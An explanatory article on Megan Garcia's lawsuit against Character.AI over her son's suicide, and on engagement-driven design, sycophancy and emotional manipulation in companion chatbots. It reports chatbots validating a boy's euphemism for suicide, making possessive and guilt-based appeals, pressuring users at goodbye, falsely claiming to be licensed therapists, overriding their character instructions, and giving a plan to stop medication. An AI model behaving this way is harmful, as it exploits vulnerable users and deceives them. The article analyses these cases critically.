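# Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI in debates on sycophancy, emotional manipulation and AI companion design

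## The death of Sewell Setzer and the lawsuit against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. For the ten months before his death, he talked, often daily, with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where people talk with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, a lawyer, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. Barron (2025), in *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself*, calls it the first suit in a US federal court to accuse an AI company of causing a user's death. The parties settled in January 2026, ten months before the scheduled trial date.

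Writers on AI safety and ethics have since used the case to argue about how chatbots hold people's attention, flatter them and win their attachment. They all draw on the same small body of information, of which the chat logs are the most reliable part. Garcia recovered some of her son's conversations by resetting his password, and Barron quotes them at length. Much of the rest consists of allegations by Garcia's lawyers, which no court ever tested.

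### How the app worked

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built conversational AI at Google before leaving in November 2021 to found Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI. They opened the app to the public in September 2022. It was free, with a faster paid version at $9.99 a month, and until the summer of 2024 it was rated suitable for twelve-year-olds. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that backs Garcia's suit, puts the app's 2025 audience at more than 20 million users a month in its *Litigation Case Study*.

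The personalities on the app are called characters. The company supplied some, and users created many more by entering a name, a description and a "definition" of how the character should behave. The company's large language model, not the user, writes the characters' replies. The model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the most likely next word from the words before it. It bases each reply on the character's description and the conversation so far. Users can also invent a persona for themselves, and Sewell had at least two.

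Section 230, a US statute, shields websites from liability for what their users post, so it matters legally how much of a chatbot's reply comes from the user and how much from the company. Garcia's lawyers therefore pleaded that the app's output was the company's own. They argued that a written description can steer the model but cannot guarantee what it will produce. Ryan Calo, a law professor interviewed for *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024), did not think the statute would protect Character.AI, and the company based its defence on other grounds.

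### April 2023 to February 2024

Sewell downloaded the app on 14 April 2023, soon after his fourteenth birthday. He tried a range of characters at first. He told one that played a therapist that no one loved him, and it replied with consoling generalities. In the logs, another early chat, with a schoolteacher character, turns into sexual role-play. Over the summer he settled on a character based on Daenerys Targaryen, a princess in the television series *Game of Thrones*. The logs contain months of romantic and often sexual conversation with it, and some of its replies were possessive.

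He gave up basketball that summer. According to Barron, he received his first demerit at school on 31 August, for falling asleep in class after a very long session on the app the day before. He received two more in September and seven in October. On a family trip to the beach, he would not leave the hotel room. His parents, who had his phone passcode, checked his social media and found nothing alarming. They sent him to a therapist. Garcia's lawyers allege that the therapist, who did not know about Character.AI, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder and blamed social media. They also allege that the app caused his decline.

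In the logs, he told another therapist character in September 2023 that he might kill himself. The character urged him not to and suggested that he talk to family or friends or call a suicide hotline. He answered, "You really don't understand." That winter he told the Daenerys character explicitly that he thought about suicide, and it tried to dissuade him. But he had also begun to write about "coming home" to Daenerys, and the chatbot responded to those messages with encouragement, asking him to get there as quickly as possible. Barron attributes the difference to his wording, because the model objected when he wrote "kill" or "suicide" but continued the love story when he used a euphemism.

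One exchange reads differently in the complaint and in the fuller log. Garcia's lawyers alleged that the character kept bringing up suicide and asked Sewell whether he "had a plan". In Barron's account, the chatbot expressed dismay and asked him why he wanted to die before it asked about a plan. Counsellors ask people at risk the same question, but they would act on the answer, whereas this conversation returned to sexual role-play within minutes.

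In February 2024 the school put him on behavioural probation. On 23 February his parents took away his phone and told him he would get it back at the end of the school year. In his journal he wrote of detaching from "reality" and of a "shift" to Westeros, the fictional land where Daenerys lives. On the evening of 28 February he found the phone and opened the app. He promised the character he would come home and said he loved it. The chatbot asked him to come home "as soon as possible". He asked what would happen if he could come home right now, and it answered, "please do my sweet king". He took his life moments later.

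Nobody disputes that these messages exist; a detective found the conversation open on Setzer's phone. Neither Setzer nor the chatbot mentions death or suicide in it. The last reply can be read as encouragement to die only in light of earlier conversations, in which "coming home" had come to mean dying for him. The judge's later order mistakenly dates the messages to 2025; Garcia's original complaint gives the date of death as 28 February 2024.

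### The complaint and the defence

Garcia's lawyers, from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed their *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) in the federal court in Orlando. The court's stamp is dated 22 October 2024, though some news reports give 23 October. The defendants were Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas, Google and its parent, Alphabet. An amended version followed on 9 November, the date Garcia (2025) gives in her testimony to the US Senate.

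Two of the claims rest on strict liability, the rule that a maker is responsible for a dangerously defective product even if it wasn't careless. The lawyers argued that the app's design was defective and that the company failed to warn children and parents of dangers it knew about. They added claims of ordinary negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress, and a claim that the sexual chats broke a Florida law protecting minors. They also listed safer designs they said the company could have chosen: a paid subscription to keep children out, in-app warnings, a way to report harmful chats, parental controls, and chatbots without humanlike features.

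Google was a defendant because of its history with the founders. In August 2024 it agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's model and rehire them. Garcia's lawyers called Google a co-creator of the app.

The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In Barron's account, they argued that the amendment protects speech itself and an audience's right to receive it, even where the author has no rights to assert. Courts have protected the words of the dead and the pamphlets of foreign propagandists, and in 2011 the Supreme Court extended the protection to video games. They argued that a conversation with a character is similar interactive fiction, so a jury may not award damages for its content. Precedent favoured the company, since parents who had sued over a song by Ozzy Osbourne, *Dungeons & Dragons* or *Mortal Kombat* after a suicide or a killing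 had lost each time.

Garcia's side replied that in all those cases a human being had an idea to communicate, and that a language model's output is not speech. Among scholars, Eugene Volokh sided with the company. He worried about a government that could forbid AI systems to produce criticism of it, which would be a loss to readers regardless of who or what wrote the text. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of AI, found the company's position "absurd" because no one is expressing anything when a model turns probabilities into text.

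The company's second argument was that Character.AI is a service, not a product, which would defeat the strict-liability claims. Calo had expected trouble on this point when the suit was filed, because courts have historically applied product liability law only to physical goods.

### The ruling of 21 May 2025

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida answered both arguments in the court's *Order* (2025), which she signed on 20 May and the court entered the next day. The defendants had asked her to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true and decide only whether the law would then offer a remedy. The order therefore contains no findings about what happened to Sewell, although its narrative section reads as if it did and people often quote it that way.

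Conway accepted part of the company's free speech argument. She held that it could invoke its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to argue for its customers' rights. But she found that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should count as speech. They had compared the model's output to video games and social media without showing how it was similar. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had distinguished an algorithm that carries out a person's decision about what to publish from an AI system left to make that decision itself. Character.AI seemed to Conway more like the latter. She concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

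Conway declined to decide whether chatbot output is speech, and she agreed with the company that the intent test Garcia's side proposed applies to cases about conduct, such as flag burning. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a summary by Garcia's lawyers, overstates the ruling as a conclusion that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires. The free-speech organisation FIRE criticises her analysis as cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The company asked for permission to appeal immediately, and FIRE supported the request.

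Conway allowed Garcia to pursue strict liability for defects in the app, but not for ideas or expressions within it. Courts do not treat ideas or words as products, but some have treated the thing that delivers them as one. Conway followed the reasoning of a Florida court that had let a plaintiff sue over the Lyft app on the theory that its design distracted a driver. The design issues Conway identified were the failure to check users' ages, the lack of a reporting tool, the absence of any way to screen out indecent content, and the programming of characters with human mannerisms. Conway treated the sexual content of the chats and the remarks about suicide as expression.

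The first three of those design choices are easy to distinguish from what a character says, but the mannerisms are harder to separate. A typed "uhm" is both a design choice and a word on the screen, and the same could be said of a declaration of love. Conway eased the difficulty by reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects, but a jury would have had to separate the design from the characters' words.

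The judge let nearly all the other claims proceed, including negligence, failure to warn, deceptive practices and the claims against Google. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the conduct had been directed at Sewell, not his mother. Alphabet left the case at Garcia's request, and Character.AI's founders kept the right to argue again that a Florida court had no authority over them.

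### Settlement

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle", according to the filing quoted in The Sun Daily's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (2026). They did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed the case and, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants settled four other families' cases at about the same time.

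No jury, then, weighed the evidence on the points where the two sides disagreed.

| Disputed point | Garcia's side | The other side, or contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Sewell thought the character was real | He was too young to understand that it was not, and wrote about Daenerys in his journal as a person | The app carried a notice that everything characters say is made up; he chatted under invented names, as role-players do |
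| Whether the chatbot encouraged suicide | It kept returning to the subject and asked him to "come home" | In the logs that Barron quotes, it argued against suicide when he named it outright |
| What lay behind his decline | The app | His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media |
| Whether the defendants knew of the danger | Google's researchers had warned about such models; former employees told Barron that suicide was a major worry on the founders' earlier chatbot | Google denied knowing of any wrongdoing by Character.AI |
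| Whether Google helped to make the app | It supplied technology, computing power and staff | Google called itself an investor and service provider, and said it had access to the models but not to the company's products or data |

### Bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, but Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company attributed its failure to high development costs and had debts of more than $50 million. Because the settlement terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much the families' lawsuits contributed.

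According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked the court to let it sell its assets free of existing claims, so that a buyer would not take on its old liabilities. The assets included users' conversations. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of that data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

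On 2 December 2026 the company named the winning bidders in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered more than $32 million for the platform, including its brand and AI models, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Smirks and Pangs intends to keep the app running, and adult users will keep their characters and chat histories. The accounts of under-18s, whom the company barred from open-ended chat in 2025, will not pass to the new owner. The bankruptcy court has set a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December.

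## Engagement-driven and humanlike design

Garcia's lawyers blamed Sewell's death on the app's design. Campaigners who cite the case often go further and argue that Character.AI made its characters humanlike in order to keep people talking. They are accusing the company of engagement optimization, which means training or designing a product so that people use it longer or return more often. The term can refer to how a company trains its model, to its product's features, or to how it hopes to make money. For Character.AI, there is good public evidence about how it hoped to make money, fair evidence about its features, and little about how it trained its model.

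### Training, features and incentives

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers adjust it by rewarding some replies over others. They can train it directly for engagement by rewarding replies that lead to longer conversations. The model may then pick up habits that hold people's attention, even if nobody planned them.

Microsoft openly optimized XiaoIce, a companion chatbot it launched in China in 2014, for engagement. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce* (2020), by XiaoIce's developers Zhou, Gao, Li and Shum, describes how they treated a chat as a series of decisions and optimized those decisions for long-term engagement, measured by the expected number of conversational turns in a session. The paper reports an average of 23 turns, more than in conversations between people, and presents this as a success.

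The equivalent claim about Character.AI rests on inference. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from a separate suit the state brought in January, alleges that the company controlled the model's training, including its "reinforcement-learning protocols". If so, the company chose what the model was rewarded for, but the allegation does not specify what that was.

Kentucky's lawyers allege that Character.AI recorded data about users' sessions for product analysis, personalization and profit, and that it created new characters to follow market trends so that people would visit and stay. The paid version offered characters with better memories. These are ways to hold an audience, which television companies also try to do.

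The incentive is the easiest of the three to establish. Character.AI had raised $150 million and sold a monthly subscription, which Sewell paid for. According to Garcia's lawyers, it also used people's conversations to train its model further. Each of these gave the company a reason to want more use, but having that incentive is weak evidence that the company acted on it.

### The argument from the case

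About two weeks after Garcia sued, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology interviewed Camille Carlton, its policy director, and Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lead lawyers. The Center's transcript, *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), contains the fullest early version of the design argument. All three speakers were on Garcia's side. The Center says it served as expert consultant to her lawyers, taught them how the technology worked and helped shape the arguments about the company's motives.

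Harris argued that a start-up that investors value at $1 billion has to justify that figure quickly, so it will seek as many users as possible, of any age, for as long as possible. In his account, it will try whatever works, including flattery, sexual conversation and false claims of expertise. He expected companion companies to compete for closeness as social media companies had competed for attention, and called this a "race to intimacy". He was deducing what such a company would do, and cited no decision by anyone at Character.AI. Later in the interview he spoke of the AI "autonomously discovering strategies" to cut users off from other people. That would make sense if the company had rewarded the model for engagement, but nobody in the conversation could document that it had.

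Carlton divided anthropomorphic design, the choices that make a machine seem human, into the model itself and the interface, meaning how the app looked and how people interacted with it. She said the company had optimized the model to be highly personal and to claim to be human, so a character might apologize for a slow reply by saying it had been having dinner. Her examples from the model also included verbal habits such as "um" and "I feel like". In the interface, she said, voice calls made the effect stronger, but Kentucky's lawyers date that feature to June 2024, four months after Sewell died.

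Anyone with the app could inspect its interface, but Carlton had to infer the model's training from its replies. The dinner could also have come from simple imitation, since a model that has learned from human writing will imitate people, even by talking about meals, unless someone trains it not to. Character.AI's help pages, which Kentucky's lawyers quote, told users that characters are "good at pretending to be real". So the company knew about the imitation and advertised it, but it could have done so without rewarding the model for longer sessions. When Harris asked what data led to the model's sexual replies, Jain answered, "We don't know." Carlton offered what she called fair assumptions, based on how other companies train their models.

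Carlton's argument was stronger on what the founders knew. She said both had co-written a paper at Google on the harms that follow when people treat AI as human. Kentucky's lawyers cite a 2022 paper on LaMDA, Google's conversational model, and allege that the founders released Character.AI later that year without completing safety work they had endorsed in the paper. That supports a charge of recklessness more than a charge that they planned to capture users by design. Shazeer's public remarks also fit less well with such a plan. He described the fun of the work as putting something out and letting people "use it however they want".

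In testimony on 16 September 2025, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Garcia herself accused companies of intentionally making children dependent on chatbots. She told senators that companies give chatbots humanlike mannerisms, design them to mirror and validate children's emotions, and equip them with memories that amount to psychological profiles. She said they do this for market share, because the industry had understood for years that "capturing our children's emotional dependence means market dominance". Her evidence about Character.AI's motives was largely Shazeer's remarks, including one about launching as fast as possible. She also mentioned a founder's joke that the product was meant to replace your mom, not Google. The remarks show haste and an ambition to provide companionship, but not a decision to make children dependent.

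Garcia testified that when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to talk to a human and get help. The logs show that one of the therapist characters did, so her statement can be true only of the Daenerys character. The logs are incomplete. Garcia also testified that her son wrote other messages in his last minutes, which her lawyers had read but she had not been allowed to see because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

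In *Move fast and break people?*, Bakir and McStay (2025) assess Character.AI and examine Garcia's suit. Most of the risks they identify concern confusion. Users may struggle to separate role-play from real life, and what Bakir and McStay call "dishonest anthropomorphism" and "emulated empathy" make this harder. They accept that companion chatbots may have benefits and recommend safer design and governance.

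The consumer group Public Citizen takes a harsher view. Its *Counterfeit Companionship* lists Sewell's death first among eleven that the group attributes to companion chatbots and similar products. The group calls these products unsafe and defective, especially for children, and puts much of the blame on an economy that rewards companies for gaining more users, more of their time and more of their secrets. Bakir and McStay's reasoning, by contrast, implies that a chatbot could be dangerous even if its maker did not care how long anyone used it.

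The commercial version of the argument can be written as four premises:

1. Longer use pays.
2. Humanlike features lengthen use.
3. Those features create attachment.
4. Attachment exposes minors to harm.

### Whether longer use pays

Character.AI's finances complicate the first premise. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company spent heavily on running its product and took in little revenue. The company told the bankruptcy court that legal costs contributed to its failure, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

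Every reply uses computing power, and Jain described the operating costs as significant. A subscriber who talked all night paid the same monthly fee as one who talked for ten minutes, and other users paid nothing. Judged by income and expense alone, the company may have lost money on its most devoted users.

Harris's argument still holds, because it was about the company's valuation. Investors can reward a young company for a large and devoted audience years before that audience covers its costs, as they did with Character.AI in 2023. Google's licensing deal the next year supports the argument less, since Google was paying for a model and the people who built it rather than for the time users spent. The premise is better stated as a claim that the company had reason to expect longer use to raise its value. That expectation was enough to create the incentive, even though it proved wrong.

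### Whether humanlike features lengthen use

People who cite the case often mention how long users spend on the app, but the figures vary widely. Garcia, relying on press reports, told the senators that users average more than two hours a day, and the Center for AI Policy's *AI Companions* puts the average at two hours. Public Citizen says the daily average is as high as 93 minutes. Kentucky's lawyers cite more than 2 billion minutes of chat a month and more than 20 million monthly users, which works out to roughly 100 minutes per user per month, or a little over three minutes a day.

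The higher averages may count only people who open the app on a given day. If so, all the figures could fit an app that most people barely use and a minority, including Sewell, use for hours. The figures don't show why that minority stays. The reason could be the characters' humanlike manner, but it could also be the stories, the sexual content or the fact that a character always answers.

The best test would compare the same app with and without its humanlike features. XiaoIce's developers showed that a company can optimize an emotional companion for long conversations and succeed, but a single average does not show how much its humanlike manner contributed. Public Citizen also cites a Harvard Business School study of six companion apps, including Character.AI. The study found that the apps often responded to a goodbye with emotional pressure and often succeeded in prolonging the chat, though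 a character could sound human without using this tactic.

Character.AI's records might settle the matter. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, the company tracked usage by platform and age group, but the state blacked out many details in the version it filed in January, including passages beside its claims about heavy use. The state filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026. The examples reported in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) are chats from 2025 and a user's complaint to the help centre. They don't show how the company trained its model or whether it measured the effect of humanlike features.

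In those chats, one chatbot called a user who felt bad about their appearance "a whale" and recommended starvation, and another encouraged self-harm. The insults fit poorly with Harris's picture of chatbots that flatter people into staying, and look more like a failure to filter what characters write. Horwitz notes that it is unclear how the chats arose. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour that October, but the company had added safety measures since 2025.

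The company could also reply that users wrote many of the characters, and that a character acts like a possessive lover because a user asked for one. Garcia had anticipated this in her complaint, arguing that a character's description influences the model but doesn't control it. Jain described a test in which Garcia's side created characters with explicit instructions not to kiss or engage in any sexual activity, and the model overrode those instructions within minutes.

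If the tests went as Jain described, they are good evidence against the claim that a character's author decides what it will do. But she did not say how many characters the testers tried or how they steered the conversations, and the testers were trying to win a case. The tests also don't show why a model would ignore its instructions. It might have learned that sexual talk holds attention, or it might have been trained on a lot of romantic fiction and follow directions badly.

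### Attachment, fiction and the disclaimer

Sewell was attached to the Daenerys character. According to his mother's complaint, he wrote in his journal that he could not go a single day without it. It is uncertain how much of this attachment the design caused.

Some people may come to these products already in difficulty. Public Citizen cites internal research at Replika, another companion company, which found that heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as illness, trauma, divorce or job loss. It also cites a four-week study by OpenAI and MIT, in which people who spent more time with a chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, though loneliness could also have driven their use. Strong attachment is not the usual result. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of American teenagers, 21 per cent found conversations with AI companions as satisfying as those with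 real friends, and 10 per cent found them more satisfying. The design may still lead an unhappy teenager to form a bond with a chatbot, but Sewell's distress and his use of the app grew together, so the case cannot separate the effect of the design from that of his distress.

Sewell's role-play was fiction, but the chatbot's character could ask things of him that a character in a novel cannot ask of a reader. He played Daenero, the twin brother and lover of Daenerys, and Jain said Sewell felt he had failed to protect her in the story. A defender of the app can say that people have always grieved over invented characters without mistaking them for real ones. In Jain's account, however, the character asked Sewell to promise that he would not be attracted to any woman in his own world, and he agreed, saying that nobody there was worth living for. The request was part of the role-play, but the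 promise affected his actual life. Bakir and McStay describe this difficulty, which can arise even when users understand what a chatbot is.

The company could also cite the app's notice that everything characters say is made up. But Jain said that its therapist characters contradicted this warning within minutes, insisting that they were real people with licences and doctorates. The testers knew they were talking to an AI, but sometimes wondered whether a human had taken over, as did some app-store reviewers.

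However, this explains less about Sewell than it first appears to. Public Citizen reports that he and Juliana Peralta both left notebooks in which they had repeatedly written "I will shift". Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, had also used Character.AI and died by suicide in November 2023. Shifting is a popular internet idea that a person can move from their current reality to one they desire. Someone who believes this can know that Daenerys is fictional and still hope to reach her, and the notice would not have changed that hope. But the idea was also circulating outside the app, and the families claim that the chatbots reinforced it.

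### Harm to minors

Attachment can make a chatbot dangerous because the user takes what it writes more seriously. A child who trusts a character may confide in it instead of in people, and may act on a reply that a casual user would laugh at. Harris pointed out that a teenager's friends may notice a worrying post on social media, but nobody else sees a chat with a companion chatbot. Garcia had warned her son about predators and sextortion, but she did not know that this kind of product existed.

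Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told the Senate Judiciary Committee that puberty makes the brain unusually sensitive to social feedback, at an age when people still find it hard to stop using something. This is a reason to think adolescents are especially vulnerable, but he was describing adolescents in general, not assessing Sewell.

Public Citizen's list of eleven deaths is mixed evidence for this premise. Eight involved ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not build as a companion, two involved Character.AI and one involved an app called Chai. Four of the dead were under 18. Attachment seems central in some cases, but a 17-year-old in Georgia obtained dangerous instructions from ChatGPT, and that kind of failure could harm a user who felt no attachment to the chatbot.

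In Sewell's case the attachment seems to have mattered, because the dangerous meaning of "come home" depended on the love story. A safeguard that interrupted the story might have helped even if the character had remained just as humanlike. Character.AI partly adopted the blunter remedy of keeping children out altogether when it banned open-ended chat for minors in 2025. Kentucky's lawyers allege that a child can still get in with a false date of birth. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) adds that the restrictions are voluntary, and that 40 attorneys general have warned the bankruptcy court that a buyer could reverse them.

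## Sycophancy, emotional manipulation and emotional dependence

Sycophancy, emotional manipulation and causing emotional dependence are separate charges, though critics of Character.AI often make the first two together and add that its chatbots made Sewell dependent. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Emotional manipulation means influencing someone through guilt, jealousy, neediness or similar pressure instead of reasons. Unlike sycophancy, it pushes people towards something other than what they seem to want. Emotional dependence is a user's reliance on a chatbot for comfort or closeness that crowds out other relationships or is distressing to stop. It could develop even if the chatbot neither flattered nor pressured the user.

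Garcia treated sycophancy and emotional manipulation separately in her written statement to the Senate, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025). She listed sycophancy as one design feature and possessiveness, which she said drives a wedge between children and other people, as another. The difference matters in practice because training a model to disagree more often would not by itself stop it from acting jealous.

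### How a model learns to please

Developers usually refine a language model with human ratings. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well on those predictions. If raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree, whether or not anyone intended it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), by a team led by W. Bradley Knox at the University of Texas at Austin, cites research that found this effect even with carefully curated ratings from professionals. It also cites an evaluation that found sycophancy in about 58 per cent of tested interactions with major models, including on questions of mathematics and medicine.

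In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, because it was too eager to please. OpenAI said the model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", in an account quoted by Knox and colleagues. The company also noted that optimizing for engagement can make sycophancy worse. The episode shows that a developer can release a sycophantic model by accident. It is not evidence about Character.AI's model, which a different company trained and Sewell used more than a year earlier.

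Garcia's original complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), mostly treats sycophancy as a property of chatbots in general. Her lawyers illustrated it with a test character called Maggie, whose description said she would never agree to tell anyone a story, but who told one as soon as a tester asked. This is a weak example, because the model was given conflicting instructions by the description and the tester, and it followed the tester. It didn't flatter anyone or give a false answer. Another test character, instructed never to swear, listed swear words on request. In a fresh conversation it hesitated first, so its behaviour varied even with the same description.

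### Sorting the messages

Sewell's own chats are better evidence, but they may not show everything the characters originally wrote. Users could rewrite a character's replies, and according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, some messages in his conversations are labeled "edited." His mother's lawyers could not tell whether the original replies had been more or less harmful.

The character came closest to sycophancy when it went along with the fantasy of another world. In an exchange from late 2023 that Barron quotes, Sewell apologized for taking so long and promised that everything would be all right once they were together. The character accepted that there was somewhere they could be together and asked him to hurry. This validated a wish that was dangerous to him. But Daenerys lives in Westeros, and nothing in a story about her would lead a model to deny that the place exists. A human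 author might have written the same lines, though one who knew the reader was a troubled 14-year-old would have had a reason to stop.

Garcia's side reproduced a similar exchange in June 2024. A tester who had identified as a minor talked with a character about leaving one reality for another, and the character warned that it was "too dangerous". When the tester then wrote about not wanting to be here any more, the character invited them to "come to my reality". Her lawyers argue that the model recognized the danger and went ahead anyway. But characters in fantasy stories often call a journey dangerous before setting out on it, so the warning may have been part of the plot.

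International Business Times' *Teen Boy Killed Himself After Falling in Love with AI* quotes the character as writing, "Stay loyal to me. Stay faithful to me," and telling Sewell not to entertain the interest of other women. This request fits the definition of emotional manipulation because it works through jealousy. It isn't sycophancy, since it asks him to give something up and doesn't agree with anything he believed or praise anything he did. A plea from the same period, "I can't do this alone anymore", also fits the definition of emotional manipulation because it works through neediness.

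Role-play explains these messages about as well. Sewell had already sworn, in a chat that Barron quotes, that Daenerys would be his "one and only love", and a model that predicts the next line of a romance might well respond by demanding that he keep his vow. Some users also seek out jealousy. Knox and colleagues point out that Character.AI offered a character named "possessive boyfriend", and when a user picks that character, it is hard to distinguish pressuring them from pleasing them. Sewell, however, picked a princess from a television series, and in the published excerpts he doesn't ask her to restrict whom he could love.

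Neither "sycophancy" nor "emotional manipulation" fits the allegation that the character kept returning to suicide. Tech Justice Law adds that it also steered Garcia's son back to "shifting". Repeating a painful subject doesn't please the user, and it doesn't necessarily press him to do anything. In her complaint, Garcia attributes the repetition to programming that makes characters seem human by having them pursue a topic instead of waiting for the user to raise it. A simpler explanation is that the model processes the earlier conversation each time it writes a reply, so a striking subject is likely to come up again.

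According to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Sewell expressed doubt about his suicide plan in that conversation, and the chatbot answered, "That's not a reason not to go through with it." Read literally, this encourages him and overrides his hesitation instead of agreeing with him, which would be far worse than repetition. But Barron, who describes what appears to be the same conversation, reports that the chatbot expressed dismay, and he does not include this line. The line has two negatives, which a model could have mixed up while arguing against suicide. Without the surrounding messages, it is weak evidence that the chatbot encouraged him.

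When Sewell explicitly mentioned suicide, the characters opposed it, which a purely sycophantic chatbot would not have done. The therapist character reasoned with him, but the Daenerys character told him, "I would never be able to forgive myself if you ended your life." This appeal to guilt counts as emotional manipulation under the definition, even though it was meant to keep him alive. Frightened friends and parents say similar things, and a message can be manipulative in this sense without being wrong. A therapist might still worry about this one because it made Sewell responsible for the feelings of a character that had none.

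When Sewell proposed to "come home" right now, the character agreed, which looks like sycophancy. It had just asked him to come as soon as possible, which looks like pressure. It was also playing a lover answering another lover in a story. The most specific failure, which none of these descriptions covers, is that the model did not connect the phrase with the suicidal thoughts he had expressed earlier. A less flattering and less jealous model could still miss a euphemism. The team behind Meena, an earlier chatbot led by Character.AI's founders, had met this problem before. A former Google employee told Barron that the team could easily get Meena to respond well to explicit talk of suicide, but that indirect language was much harder.

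### One death under two headings

Knox and colleagues use the case under two different traits of AI companions that might do harm. Their paper analyses four such traits in detail and fourteen more briefly. For each of the four, they link the trait to possible causes, such as commercial incentives, and to resulting harms, such as lost autonomy or death.

They first discuss Sewell in a short passage on sycophancy. They argue that a chatbot that never criticizes can become an echo chamber and draw its user into delusion, and they write that his suicide "appeared to involve an AI-facilitated delusion". They discuss him again under "high attachment anxiety", a term they take from the psychology of insecure relationships. A companion with this trait acts needy, objects when the user spends time with other people and reacts badly when the user is unavailable. They describe Sewell as a boy who grew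 more isolated as his relationship with a possessive chatbot intensified.

They propose several possible causes of attachment anxiety in AI companions. A company might optimize its model for engagement, and training might then reinforce jealous behaviour because it keeps users engaged. Or the model might have learned jealousy from the many possessive lovers in its training text. The companion then discourages other relationships, and the user sees less of other people to avoid upsetting it. This leads to isolation and dependence, which they write appear to have contributed to Sewell's death. They state that every link, from cause to trait and from trait to harm, is a hypothesis for later studies to test.

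Their example of the trait supports the second starting point. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisted to the journalist Kevin Roose that he was unhappily married and in love with it, although Roose had told it the opposite. Bing was a search assistant, not a companion app, so possessive talk can evidently appear in products that weren't built for romance. The exchange also shows that possessiveness can be very different from sycophancy, since the chatbot contradicted Roose about his own marriage.

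The two accounts of Sewell's death are compatible, since a character can both agree that Westeros is real and object to him having girlfriends, but they depend on different facts. The sycophancy account requires that Sewell held a false belief that the chatbot strengthened, and his journal offers only ambiguous support for that. The attachment account requires that he withdrew from people at least partly because of the character's possessiveness. He gave up basketball in the summer of 2023, before the loyalty request late that year, although there may have been earlier messages like it. Knox and colleagues cite the same article by Roose in both passages, so their second use of the case adds an interpretation but no new evidence.

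### What companion chatbots do in tests

Researchers can study manipulation without knowing why a model behaves as it does. A Harvard Business School study by Julian De Freitas (not the Character.AI founder) and colleagues examined how AI companions respond when users say goodbye. Goodbyes are useful to study because the user has made clear that they want to leave, so a reply that tries to keep them there can't be sycophancy. Knox and colleagues report that the companions commonly answered with guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or language suggesting that the user needed permission to leave. The De Freitas study is good evidence about what these products write and whether people stay a little longer, but staying a little longer is far from dependence.

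The test of sycophancy closest to Sewell's situation used characters that posed as therapists on the same app. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report for the consumer groups U.S. PIRG Education Fund and Consumer Federation of America, describes conversations with five characters, four therapists and one psychiatrist. One researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with their antidepressants. Each character had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages.

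The characters were cautious at first. When the user first suggested stopping the medication, one of the therapists asked about side effects and whether the user had spoken to a doctor. About fifteen messages later, it praised the user's bravery. It became cautious again when the user asked whether stopping was a good idea, but about fifty messages after its first warning, it gave the user a plan for reducing the dose. The psychiatrist character resisted for longer but eventually produced a plan too. All five characters claimed that the conversations were confidential, although the company's terms allow it to share users' data.

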